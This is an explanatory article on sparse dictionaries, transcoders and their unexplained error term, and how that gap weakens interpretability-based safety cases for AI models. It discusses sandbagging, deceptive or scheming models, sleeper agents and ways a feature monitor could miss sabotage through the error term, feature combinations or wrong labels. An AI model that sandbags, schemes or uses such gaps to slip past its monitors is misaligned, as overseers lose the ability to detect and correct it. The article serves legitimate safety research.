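# Safety arguments when an interpretability method leaves part of a model unexplained

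## What does a sparse dictionary explain, and what does it leave over?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers break the numbers inside the network into parts and try to give each part a role that a person can understand. They have to do this after training, because training produces the network's internal rules, and developers design only the training process. If researchers could read those rules reliably, they could look for dangerous tendencies that testing missed, and a developer could cite the results when arguing that the model is safe to release.

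A sparse dictionary closely approximates the network's internal state as a sum of a few parts, many of which have readable meanings. Nobody can interpret the difference between this sum and the true state, so a safety argument based on the readable parts also needs some account of the rest.

### Activations, the residual stream and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one using a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. You can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

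Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token position carries a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions to that sum. With $r$ for the residual stream as it enters the layer:

$$r_{\text{mid}} = r + \text{Attention}(r), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(r_{\text{mid}})$$

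Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) processes each position separately. Both change the residual stream only by adding to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream is the model's main channel and is unrelated to the residue that an interpretability method leaves unexplained.

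A single entry of an activation rarely means much, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, described in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept has its own direction in activation space and only a few concepts are present at once. Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, so they cannot find all of these directions. Dictionary methods learn a much longer list of directions, called features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in 2024, and found a feature that is strongly active almost only on references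 to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, though many features have no such clear interpretation.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network that researchers train to copy activations through a bottleneck. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a long list of feature activations $x_i$, one for each dictionary entry:

$$x_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot a + c_i)$$

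Here $w_i$ and $c_i$ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions $d_i$, each scaled by its feature activation, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat a = \sum_i x_i d_i + b$$

The result $\hat a$ is the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise the squared distance between $a$ and $\hat a$ plus a penalty that grows with the feature activations. The penalty pushes most of the activations $x_i$ to zero, so the list of active features is short enough for a person to look at. Newer designs such as TopK get the same effect by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

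Training a sparse dictionary deliberately sacrifices some accuracy to keep the features sparse. A looser sparsity penalty or a larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that, taken to the extreme, this gives one dictionary entry per data point, which reconstructs the activations perfectly without explaining them. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had between 1 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

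The mismatch has a name, the error term $e$, and with it the split becomes an equation:

$$a = \sum_i x_i d_i + b + e$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity $a = \hat a + e$ to redraw a whole language model as a graph of features and error terms. The identity holds exactly for every activation, but only because $e$ is defined as $a - \hat a$. It would also hold for a dictionary of random directions, with a larger $e$, so it gives no evidence that the dictionary is any good. It is useful because it accounts for the whole activation, with everything the features fail to capture kept in $e$, a vector with as many dimensions as the activation. What $e$ contains has to be determined empirically.

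### A worked example

Take an activation with three numbers, $a = (4, 6, 1)$, and a dictionary of four directions:

| Feature | Direction $d_i$ | $d_i \cdot a$ | Encoder constant $c_i$ | Feature activation $x_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 7.2 | −2.2 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 4.4 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

For simplicity the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Features 1 and 2 are active, and ReLU switches the other two off. With $b = (0, 0.5, 0)$ the reconstruction is

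$$\hat a = 5\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.5, 0) = (3, 6, 2)$$

and the error term is $e = (4, 6, 1) - (3, 6, 2) = (1, 0, -1)$.

The standard summary of how much a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the average squared length of the error by the average squared distance of activations from their mean $\bar a$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \bar a\|^2}$$

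An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is the score for guessing the mean every time. Researchers compute FVU over many thousands of tokens, but one activation is enough to show the arithmetic. If the mean is $(1, 2, 1)$, then $a$ differs from it by $(3, 4, 0)$, which has squared length 25. The error has squared length 2. So the FVU is 2/25, or 8%, and a paper would report 92% of variance explained.

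How much the 8% matters depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose a later neuron computes the first number minus the third. It gets 4 − 1 = 3 from the true activation but 3 − 2 = 1 from the reconstruction, so two thirds of its input came from the 8%. A neuron that uses only the second number gets 6 either way.

The FVU can also mislead because, in many language models, a few activation entries take enormous values at a few token positions, which puts most of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well can have a low FVU even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026) calculate the size of this distortion in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU over everything else is about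 $1/(1-w)$ times the reported one. Their SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, a factor of about 890. The factor was only about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, the open set of dictionaries that Google trained on its Gemma 3 models, so the severity of the problem varies widely between models.

### Transcoders

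An SAE reconstructs the activation it takes as input. It describes the model's state at one point but doesn't explain the computation that turns this state into the next one. A transcoder has the same architecture, but it takes an MLP's input $r$ and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its error term is $\text{MLP}(r) - \text{TC}(r)$, where $\text{TC}(r)$ is the transcoder's output. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and study a sparse, partly readable version of the MLP's computation.

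The gain is in tracing how one feature leads to another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the case of a feature for Polish surnames that helps to switch on some later feature. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, a researcher can confirm this for one input at a time, but cannot say whether English surnames would do the same. Between two transcoder features, the direct contribution at a given token is the activation of the earlier feature times a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later one's encoder direction. That number is the same for every input. (Contributions that pass through attention need further terms.)

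In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with these transcoders, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of their test prompts, which excluded easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they add the error terms back in as fixed quantities, which makes the outputs match exactly. In the resulting graphs, the error terms appear as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. Both kinds of dictionary are now easy to obtain. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

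### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether an internal quantity matters by changing it and watching the output. One way to do this is patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the output of one MLP. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt with that saved output pasted in, and check how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Everything the two prompts share, such as being in English and about a landmark, stays fixed.

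Ablation removes a value by overwriting it, and the variants differ in what goes in its place:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the average value over some reference set of inputs.
- Resampling ablation puts in the value from another input, usually repeated over many such inputs.

Zero-ablating the error term means setting $e$ to zero in the identity, which leaves $\sum_i x_i d_i + b$, or $\hat a$. In the worked example, $(4, 6, 1)$ becomes $(3, 6, 2)$. Substituting the reconstruction for the activation is therefore the same intervention as zero-ablating the error term. Likewise, swapping an MLP for its transcoder zero-ablates the transcoder's error term. The rise in the model's prediction loss after such a swap, which Delisle and Tan call the splice cost, therefore measures what the error term contributes, at least on the inputs tested.

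Mean-ablating $e$ adds the average error to the reconstruction, and resampling adds the error from some other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both delete only the information that varies across the reference set and keep whatever is constant. If the error term contained the same vector on every reference prompt, mean ablation would leave that vector in place, and only zero ablation would remove it. However, zero is an arbitrary value, and forcing it can push the network into states that it never reaches in normal use, so that some of the damage comes from giving later layers unusual inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which runs the model once on an average value, from resampling ablation, which averages the effects of many different values. In a nonlinear network, the two can give different results. A claim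 that "ablating the error term changes little" is therefore incomplete unless it states what replaced the error term.

### Rebuilding an activation is not explaining it

The reconstruction uses the feature activations and directions but not the labels. If a researcher labels feature 1 in the worked example "French text" and it actually responds to legal text, $\hat a$ is still $(3, 6, 2)$ and the FVU is still 8%. The unexplained part of a model therefore includes every active feature whose label is wrong, too vague or missing, as well as the error term.

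Misleading feature labels are common enough to matter. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature automatically labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but the word "Hates" in film titles did. A label can also be right about the texts that activate a feature while the feature fails to activate on other texts of the same kind. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by having a language model write new texts similar to a feature's known examples and counting how often the feature activates. This second failure is worse for a safety argument, because it means an inactive deception feature is only weak evidence that no deception was occurring.

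Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured how much worse a reconstruction gets when feature activations have to be guessed from written labels. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and had a language model write a one-sentence label for each feature. They then replaced the encoder with another language model, which guessed how active each feature should be from its label and the surrounding text, and passed the guesses through the decoder back into Pythia. With the true feature activations, Pythia predicted text about as well as an earlier version of itself that had seen 25% of the training data. With the guessed activations, it fell to the level of a version that had seen 10–15%, roughly as bad as deleting the MLP's output. The error term accounts for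 the drop to 25%, and the labels and the model that interpreted them account for the rest.

False positives caused most of the drop in performance. A guesser that was right about 99% of the inactive features would still switch on more than 300 that should be off, ten times the number that are really active, and the actual guesser was right about only around 80%. The experiment used a small model and short labels, and the rewritten model did better than deletion when Paulo and Belrose calibrated the guesses against the true distribution of activations, so better labels would presumably narrow the gap. But the experiment shows that a dictionary can carry much more information than its labels do.

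One possible way to close the gap is to describe activations in text that is detailed enough to reconstruct them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions recovered 60–80% of the variance, but they also contained plainly false claims, such as naming a particular king when the input text had mentioned only a dynasty. Their themes were usually right and auditors found them useful, but the training objective rewards any text that helps reconstruct the activation, even if it is false.

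The features may also not belong to the model at all. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point. They partly fixed this instability by removing the dominant direction from the SAE's input. After that, 73–99.5% of the top 50 recurred, depending on the model, though across whole dictionaries the rate stayed between 44% and 68%.

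Transcoders add a further gap, because a transcoder can predict an MLP's output well without performing the same computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit of several steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the circuit with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a proposed remedy: training the transcoder to match the original network's derivatives as well as its outputs, so that the two also respond alike to small changes.

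Finally, the dictionary does not cover some parts of the model. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* take the attention patterns as given, so they show which information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature marking the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph would omit this even if every error node were zero.

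## How would a safety argument use interpretability, and where does the error term weaken it?

A dictionary with gaps like these can still help researchers explore a model. The gaps matter more when a developer cites the dictionary as a reason to release the model, because the developer then has to argue from the features to how the model will behave in use. Such arguments usually take the form of a safety case, which AI developers have borrowed from older safety-critical industries.

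### The parts of a safety case

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) follows the Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case consists of a claim (such as "this model will not sabotage our code when our engineers use it"), evidence (such as test results), and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even if all the evidence is accurate.

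The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an inability argument. The evidence might be that the model failed a set of hacking tests. One defeater is that the model failed them on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The test results would still be correct, but the claim would no longer follow from them, and the developer would need further evidence to rule out sandbagging. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, asks developers to actively search for defeaters and record each one with their answer to it, to guard against confirmation bias. It also accepts inductive steps, which generalise from examples, only where there is no deductive alternative.

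Inability arguments stop working once a model is capable enough to do serious harm. The developer then has to argue that the model won't do that harm, and behavioural tests are weak evidence for this if the model can recognise a test. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers can reduce sandbagging on ability tests by fine-tuning the model on correct answers, but that it is unclear whether anything similar exists for tests of a model's intentions. Without such a method, high confidence would require checking every high-risk situation the model might meet. Interpretability offers a different kind of evidence, because a model that behaves well only when watched should differ internally from one that behaves well in general.

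### Grosse's sketch

In November 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, in which its researcher Roger Grosse describes what a safety case of this kind might look like. ASL-4 is a level in the company's risk policy for models that could contribute to catastrophes. The relevant threats here are that a model might sabotage the organisation running it or undermine human oversight. Grosse says the sketches are hypothetical and concedes that none of them fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

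The interpretability sketch begins with a sparse autoencoder or a similar dictionary. Researchers look for worrying features by automatically labelling the dictionary's features and by checking which ones become active when they instruct or perturb the model to be misaligned. They sort the worrying features into two groups. High-concern features, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in legitimate use. Medium-concern features are a problem only in some contexts. For example, lying is acceptable when the model plays a character in a game.

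The developer then monitors these features in internal and external deployment. If the features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. This rule works only if false alarms are very rare. It could not apply to a feature for lying, because bluffing in a card game would activate that feature and get the model withdrawn. The monitoring also triggers a detailed analysis of the session, which can help the developer decide what an alarm meant.

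Monitoring in deployment does not show whether the model behaved honestly in the tests before deployment. For that, the sketch uses steering, which means changing a feature's activation while the model runs. If a feature represents the belief "this is a test", researchers can turn it down and see whether the model becomes more capable or less well behaved. For a feature with activation $x_i$ and direction $d_i$, setting the activation to $x_i'$ changes the model's internal state to

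$$a' = a + (x_i' - x_i)\,d_i$$

The steering leaves the rest of $a$ unchanged, including the error term. If the model represents part of the belief in the error term, the steering doesn't change that part.

Later trials of this idea had modest results. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with SAE features related to evaluation partially uncovers sandbagging. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a small study, researchers told the open model Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag, then steered it with 15 features: five related to sandbagging, five to general expertise and five to neither. Steering recovered at most about 25% of the model's true capabilities, less than other methods do. The relevant features did only slightly better than the unrelated ones, which suggests that some of the effect came from disturbing the model in any way. The model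 was also sandbagging because it was told to, and a model with its own reasons to sandbag might respond differently. Still, if steering typically recovers a quarter of a hidden ability or less, a negative result from a steering test is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden abilities.

The last step is validation. Researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, and check that the features of concern become active when these models misbehave. They can also suppress those features and see whether the misbehaviour stops. To test the whole procedure, the sketch adds a game in which a red team tries to produce a misaligned model that can defect undetected in some specific context, and a blue team tries to catch it with the interpretability tools.

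### Finding a feature that almost never fires

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, commenting on the post, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern in the first place. Dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in its training data, and these features, by definition, hardly ever occur in ordinary use. Researchers would therefore need data from outside ordinary use, and Goldowsky-Dill went through several possible sources:

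- They could train the dictionary on the model as it was before safety training, and hope that the features carry over.
- They could run the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write itself.
- They could prompt the model to behave badly, though a developer would not want it to take catastrophic actions even when told to.
- They could perturb its activations until it behaves badly.

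All of these depend on the feature working the same way when the deployed model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could collect enough evidence to make this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident of it. Evidence is easier to collect for features of medium concern, because a model playing a shady car salesman provides plenty of harmless lies to learn from. Even then, someone would have to check that the feature also fires when the model falsely claims that sabotaged code is safe.

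Grosse replied that finding features of high concern is an open problem and might turn out to be infeasible. Single features may not be specific enough, so the alarm might have to depend on a circuit or a combination of features. Grosse gave the example of an alarm that fires when a feature for harmful intent is active and features attributing the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms from novelists. But besides missing cases where the intent feature fails to fire, the alarm would now also miss cases where a fiction feature fires when it shouldn't.

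An SAE's training objective is an average over tokens, so adding a feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of them, with typical squared size $m^2$, can lower the average squared error by at most about $p\,m^2$. This limit is 100,000 times smaller for a feature active on one token in a billion than for an equally large one active on one token in 10,000. Because the dictionary has a limited number of entries, training will tend to use them for the common feature. The rare feature's contribution to the activation then ends up in the error term or is approximated by other features with different labels. The properties that make a feature suitable for the withdrawal rule therefore also make a dictionary likely to leave it out.

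### The hidden premise

Written out as premises, the argument for monitoring runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers have a dictionary for the model and have identified a set of features, $H$, whose labels describe dangerous intentions.
2. In legitimate use, the features in $H$ are almost never active.
3. In the model organisms, the features in $H$ were active when the organisms misbehaved, and suppressing those features stopped the misbehaviour.
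4. *(Hidden premise)* In the deployed model, any dangerous behaviour would have to pass through the features in $H$.
5. The developer monitors $H$ throughout deployment and withdraws the model before repeated alarms turn into serious harm.
6. Therefore the model cannot carry out sabotage without the developer noticing.

Grosse's sketch explicitly makes a claim close to the conclusion, that the model will be unable to sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering the monitoring. The fourth premise would make this true, but its only direct support is the third, which concerns other models. Inferring the fourth from the third is an inductive step of the kind that *Assurance 2.0* discourages, and the argument depends mostly on it.

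An alarm could work under a slightly weaker condition, that some feature in $H$ is active whenever the model does something dangerous, even if that feature plays no part in causing it. But a correlation that held in the model organisms could easily fail to hold in a new model or on unusual inputs. A causal route is a better reason to expect the alarm to keep working, which is why the suppression tests matter.

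How the researchers suppress a feature also affects what they learn. If they subtract $x_i d_i$ from the true activation, the error term stays in place. If the misbehaviour then stops, the error term could not sustain it alone, at least on those inputs, which supports the hidden premise. If they instead run the model on the reconstruction with feature $i$ removed, they also delete the error term. Either removal may have stopped the misbehaviour, so the result does not support the premise.

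Anthropic gives some reason to believe the premise in a post about detecting sleeper agents (models trained to defect when they see a trigger). It suggests that a model acting deceptively may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, in which case its activations should contain some trace of the deception. That seems plausible for plans that take several steps and need the model to keep track of what it is hiding. But the detectors in that post use a direction in the whole activation, including the error term. Deception could leave a trace there without activating a feature that somebody has found and labelled correctly.

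The model might also learn to suppress the labelled features. The post recommends that developers not train the model against the features they plan to monitor, so that it gets no signal about how to evade them. Grosse considers it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its own activations without such a signal, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify this. One commenter proposed testing it directly by asking Claude for a San Francisco travel guide that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and checking whether larger models are better at this. Poor performance would be reassuring about deliberate evasion, but it would reveal little about the error term, which can carry a dangerous signal simply because the dictionary never learned that direction.

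Another commenter objected to the hidden premise itself. Suppressing a feature in a model organism gives some evidence about which features contribute to sabotage, but the same behaviour could come from an unknown combination of features, a feature the researchers missed, or a mechanism that does not consist of features. The evidence should also get weaker as models become more capable and have more ways to commit sabotage. A respondent said the evidence would be convincing if the feature were necessary for every defection in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if the researchers found it with very little searching over the defection cases. Under those conditions, the respondent estimated the chance of catching any particular attempt by a scheming model at above about 80%, which would leave less than a fifth of the original risk.

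The condition about searching matters because a dictionary can contain millions of features, and with only a few model organisms to fit, some feature will probably separate the bad behaviour from the good by luck. The sketch assumes three organisms, which another commenter thought gave little statistical power. The reply also expressed doubt that anyone would find a feature that met both conditions. Such a feature does seem valuable, but an estimate of 80% seems far weaker than the claim that a model "cannot carry out sabotage without the developer noticing".

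### How the hidden premise can fail

In the worked example with the activation $(4, 6, 1)$, a later neuron that subtracted the third number from the first got 3 from the true activation but only 1 from the reconstruction. Suppose this neuron starts some dangerous behaviour and is active only when the difference is above 2. The true activation would then trigger the behaviour, but the reconstruction would not, because it leaves out the error term. Both active features could have accurate labels that describe something harmless, and a monitor that watched every feature in the dictionary would miss the danger.

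Suppose instead that the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a_2 - 5)$, where $a_2$ is the second number in the activation. Feature 1 contributes 4 to $a_2$, feature 2 contributes 1.5 and the constant vector contributes 0.5. With only one of the features present, the total is 4.5 or 2, and the neuron stays off. With both, the total is 6, and the neuron is active. The error term contributes nothing here, so even a dictionary that left no error would not help if the monitor checks features one at a time. In a realistic case, features for deleting files and for backup servers might both be routine in an engineer's session, and a model that deletes the backups might activate only those two. Catching this would take a rule about combinations of features, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

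A third kind of failure occurs when a dangerous feature is missing from the dictionary or has the wrong label. If it is missing, its contribution may fall into the error term, and measuring the error term's effect could detect it. But other features in the dictionary may also approximate the missing one, and then the reconstruction looks accurate while the labels describe something else. A wrong label, as in the "French text" case, leaves the error term unchanged.

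So a developer who proved that the error term has no effect on dangerous behaviour would have answered one defeater and part of another, but would still need separate evidence for labels and combinations. The error term is still a special problem because it has no list of parts to go through, whereas the other failures involve features that a researcher can look up, test on new text and relabel.

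### Three claims of rising strength

How much all this matters depends on what the developer wants to claim.

The most modest claim is "we found a problem". In one exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, doing whatever it believed the reward models (the networks that score answers during training) would rate highly. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) recounts that one team quickly identified it by looking at which SAE features became active when they prompted the model to show "potentially concerning behaviors", and then reading the training examples on which the same feature fired. The discovery would have been just as valid if the dictionary had missed most of the model, because the team needed only one informative feature and could check its meaning against the training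 data. Other problems might still remain in the error term.

"We looked and found none" is harder to support. As a report of a search it may be perfectly true, but in a safety case it has to count as evidence of safety, and how much it counts depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a dangerous tendency, and let $s$ be the probability that the search would find such a tendency if it existed. Assume for simplicity that the search never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after an unsuccessful search is

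$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{1 - p\,s}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1.1% if the search would succeed 90% of the time, but only to about 5.3% if it would succeed half the time.

The error term limits how large $s$ can be. Let $q$ be the probability that a dangerous tendency, if there is one, works through the error term without activating any labelled feature. A search that relies on the labelled features then succeeds with probability at most $1-q$. If $q$ is one half, even a search with perfect labels and unlimited time cannot bring the probability of danger below 5.3%. If nobody has bounded $q$, it could be close to 1, and the search may have barely changed the probability of danger. A developer making this claim therefore needs some evidence that $q$ is small, though not that it is zero.

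The strongest claim is "there is none", which covers every input the model could meet in the stated setting, including rare inputs and ones an attacker has chosen. Grosse's conclusion that the model will be unable to commit sabotage without triggering the monitoring is a claim of this kind. To support it, a developer would have to show that the error term cannot let dangerous behaviour get past the monitor on any of those inputs, and also rule out the failures of labels and combinations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of interpretability. A weaker claim can still be useful. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

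The universal claim also brings back a problem that interpretability was meant to avoid. Behavioural tests can cover only a small share of the situations a model will meet, whereas a correct account of its internal mechanism would also apply to untested situations. But if researchers can measure the error term's effects only by running the model on examples, their knowledge of that part of the model has the same limited coverage as a behavioural test.

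## What is in the error term, and does it carry anything that matters for safety?

The error term is the part of the model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Some of it may come from features the dictionary never learned, some from structure that doesn't consist of features at all, and the rest from mistakes in how the dictionary represents features it did learn. These sources are not equally worrying, because a missing feature could represent an intention to deceive, while a slightly wrong estimate of a known feature is probably harmless.

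### Splitting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to work out how much of each there is. They assume that an activation is a sum of true features plus a dense remainder, which could be noise or anything else that a short list of directions can't describe. Write $t_i$ for the direction of the $i$-th true feature and $s_i$ for its strength, and suppose the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common of $n$ true features. Leaving out the constant vector, the error term is

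$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} s_i t_i}_{\text{absent features}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(s_i t_i - x_i d_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}} \;+\; \text{dense remainder}$$

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can compute these sums directly. As a proxy, Engels and colleagues measured how well a single matrix can predict the error $e$ from the activation $a$. They chose the matrix $B$ that makes $e - Ba$ as small as possible on average, and they call $Ba$ the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and tested it on another 97,000. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2.

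Absent features should show up mostly as linear error, because a matrix can pick them out if they lie in directions that the learned features don't use. Introduced error depends on the encoder, which is not linear. In the worked example with $a = (4, 6, 1)$, feature 1 had the activation $\text{ReLU}(p - 2.2)$, where $p$ is the component of $a$ along the feature's direction. Ignoring the other features, the error along that direction is all of $p$ when $p$ is below 2.2 and the feature is off, but stays at 2.2 when $p$ is larger, so no straight line fits the error over both ranges.

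A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector, and up to 72% for some dictionaries. In a dictionary with 16,000 features, about 60 of them active per token, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were roughly equal. A linear function also explained around 90% of the variation in the error's squared length, so a researcher can tell fairly well from an activation how badly the dictionary will do on it.

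The half of the error that the matrix can predict is still not understood, because the matrix takes the whole activation as input, including everything the features missed, and outputs another unlabelled vector. If the dictionary lacked a direction for concealed intent, the matrix would predict the resulting error very accurately, and that error would count as linear.

### What larger dictionaries don't remove

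In the middle layer that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear share of the total variance stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, so long as the number of active features stayed fixed. The total error did shrink with size, following a power law that levels off at a constant. With $m$ for the number of features, $c$ for that constant and $h$ for the nonlinear share, the fraction of variance unexplained is roughly

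$$\text{FVU}(m) \approx \underbrace{h}_{\text{nonlinear error}} + \underbrace{(c - h)}_{\text{lasting linear error}} + \underbrace{k\,m^{-\alpha}}_{\text{absent features}}$$

where $k$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. Only the last term goes away as $m$ increases. The fitted $c$ was larger than $h$, so some linear error would remain even in an enormous dictionary. If a dictionary left 30% of the variance unexplained and half of that was nonlinear (numbers chosen for illustration), no amount of widening at the same sparsity would get the figure below 15%.

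Allowing more features to be active reduces the nonlinear error but gives people longer lists to read. At several other layers, in the 9-billion-parameter model and a smaller one, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider, though few dictionaries were available there and the trend is uncertain. Large dictionaries tend to have big errors on the same tokens as small ones, so an auditor could use a small dictionary, which takes less compute, to find the contexts that a large one will explain badly.

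Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error, though their evidence is only suggestive. They took reconstructions, which are sums of known features, and passed them through the dictionary again with noise added at different points. Their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with noise added to the output, which imitates introduced error, and their estimate of the dense remainder correlated at 0.98 with noise added to the input, which imitates that remainder. But the same check failed on sums of random vectors, so the method depends on real activations being arranged much like the features of existing dictionaries.

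They also trained a second dictionary on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated score. These gaps are small, and if the nonlinear error were just noise, its dictionary should have done much worse. The result is consistent with introduced error, which contains scaled-down or distorted copies of real features, but also with real features that a linear formula can't capture.

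Better encoding did not help much either. Engels and colleagues held the dictionary directions fixed and searched for better feature activations for each input. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So if the nonlinear error is a mistake of the dictionary, it comes mainly from the learned directions or the limit on how many can be active, rather than from the encoder.

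Training data matters more, at least for the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with dictionaries trained only on clinical text, both for Gemma 2 9B. The specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. One would expect this if much of the linear error consists of features that a dictionary could learn with the right data and enough capacity.

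### Are the errors worse than noise?

A large error would be tolerable if it did not affect the later layers. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing residual stream activations with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. He measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when they stay the same and grows as they diverge. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. The ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7 for dictionaries trained on attention outputs. Gurnee called the residual stream errors pathological because they seemed to fall in the directions that the model is sensitive to.

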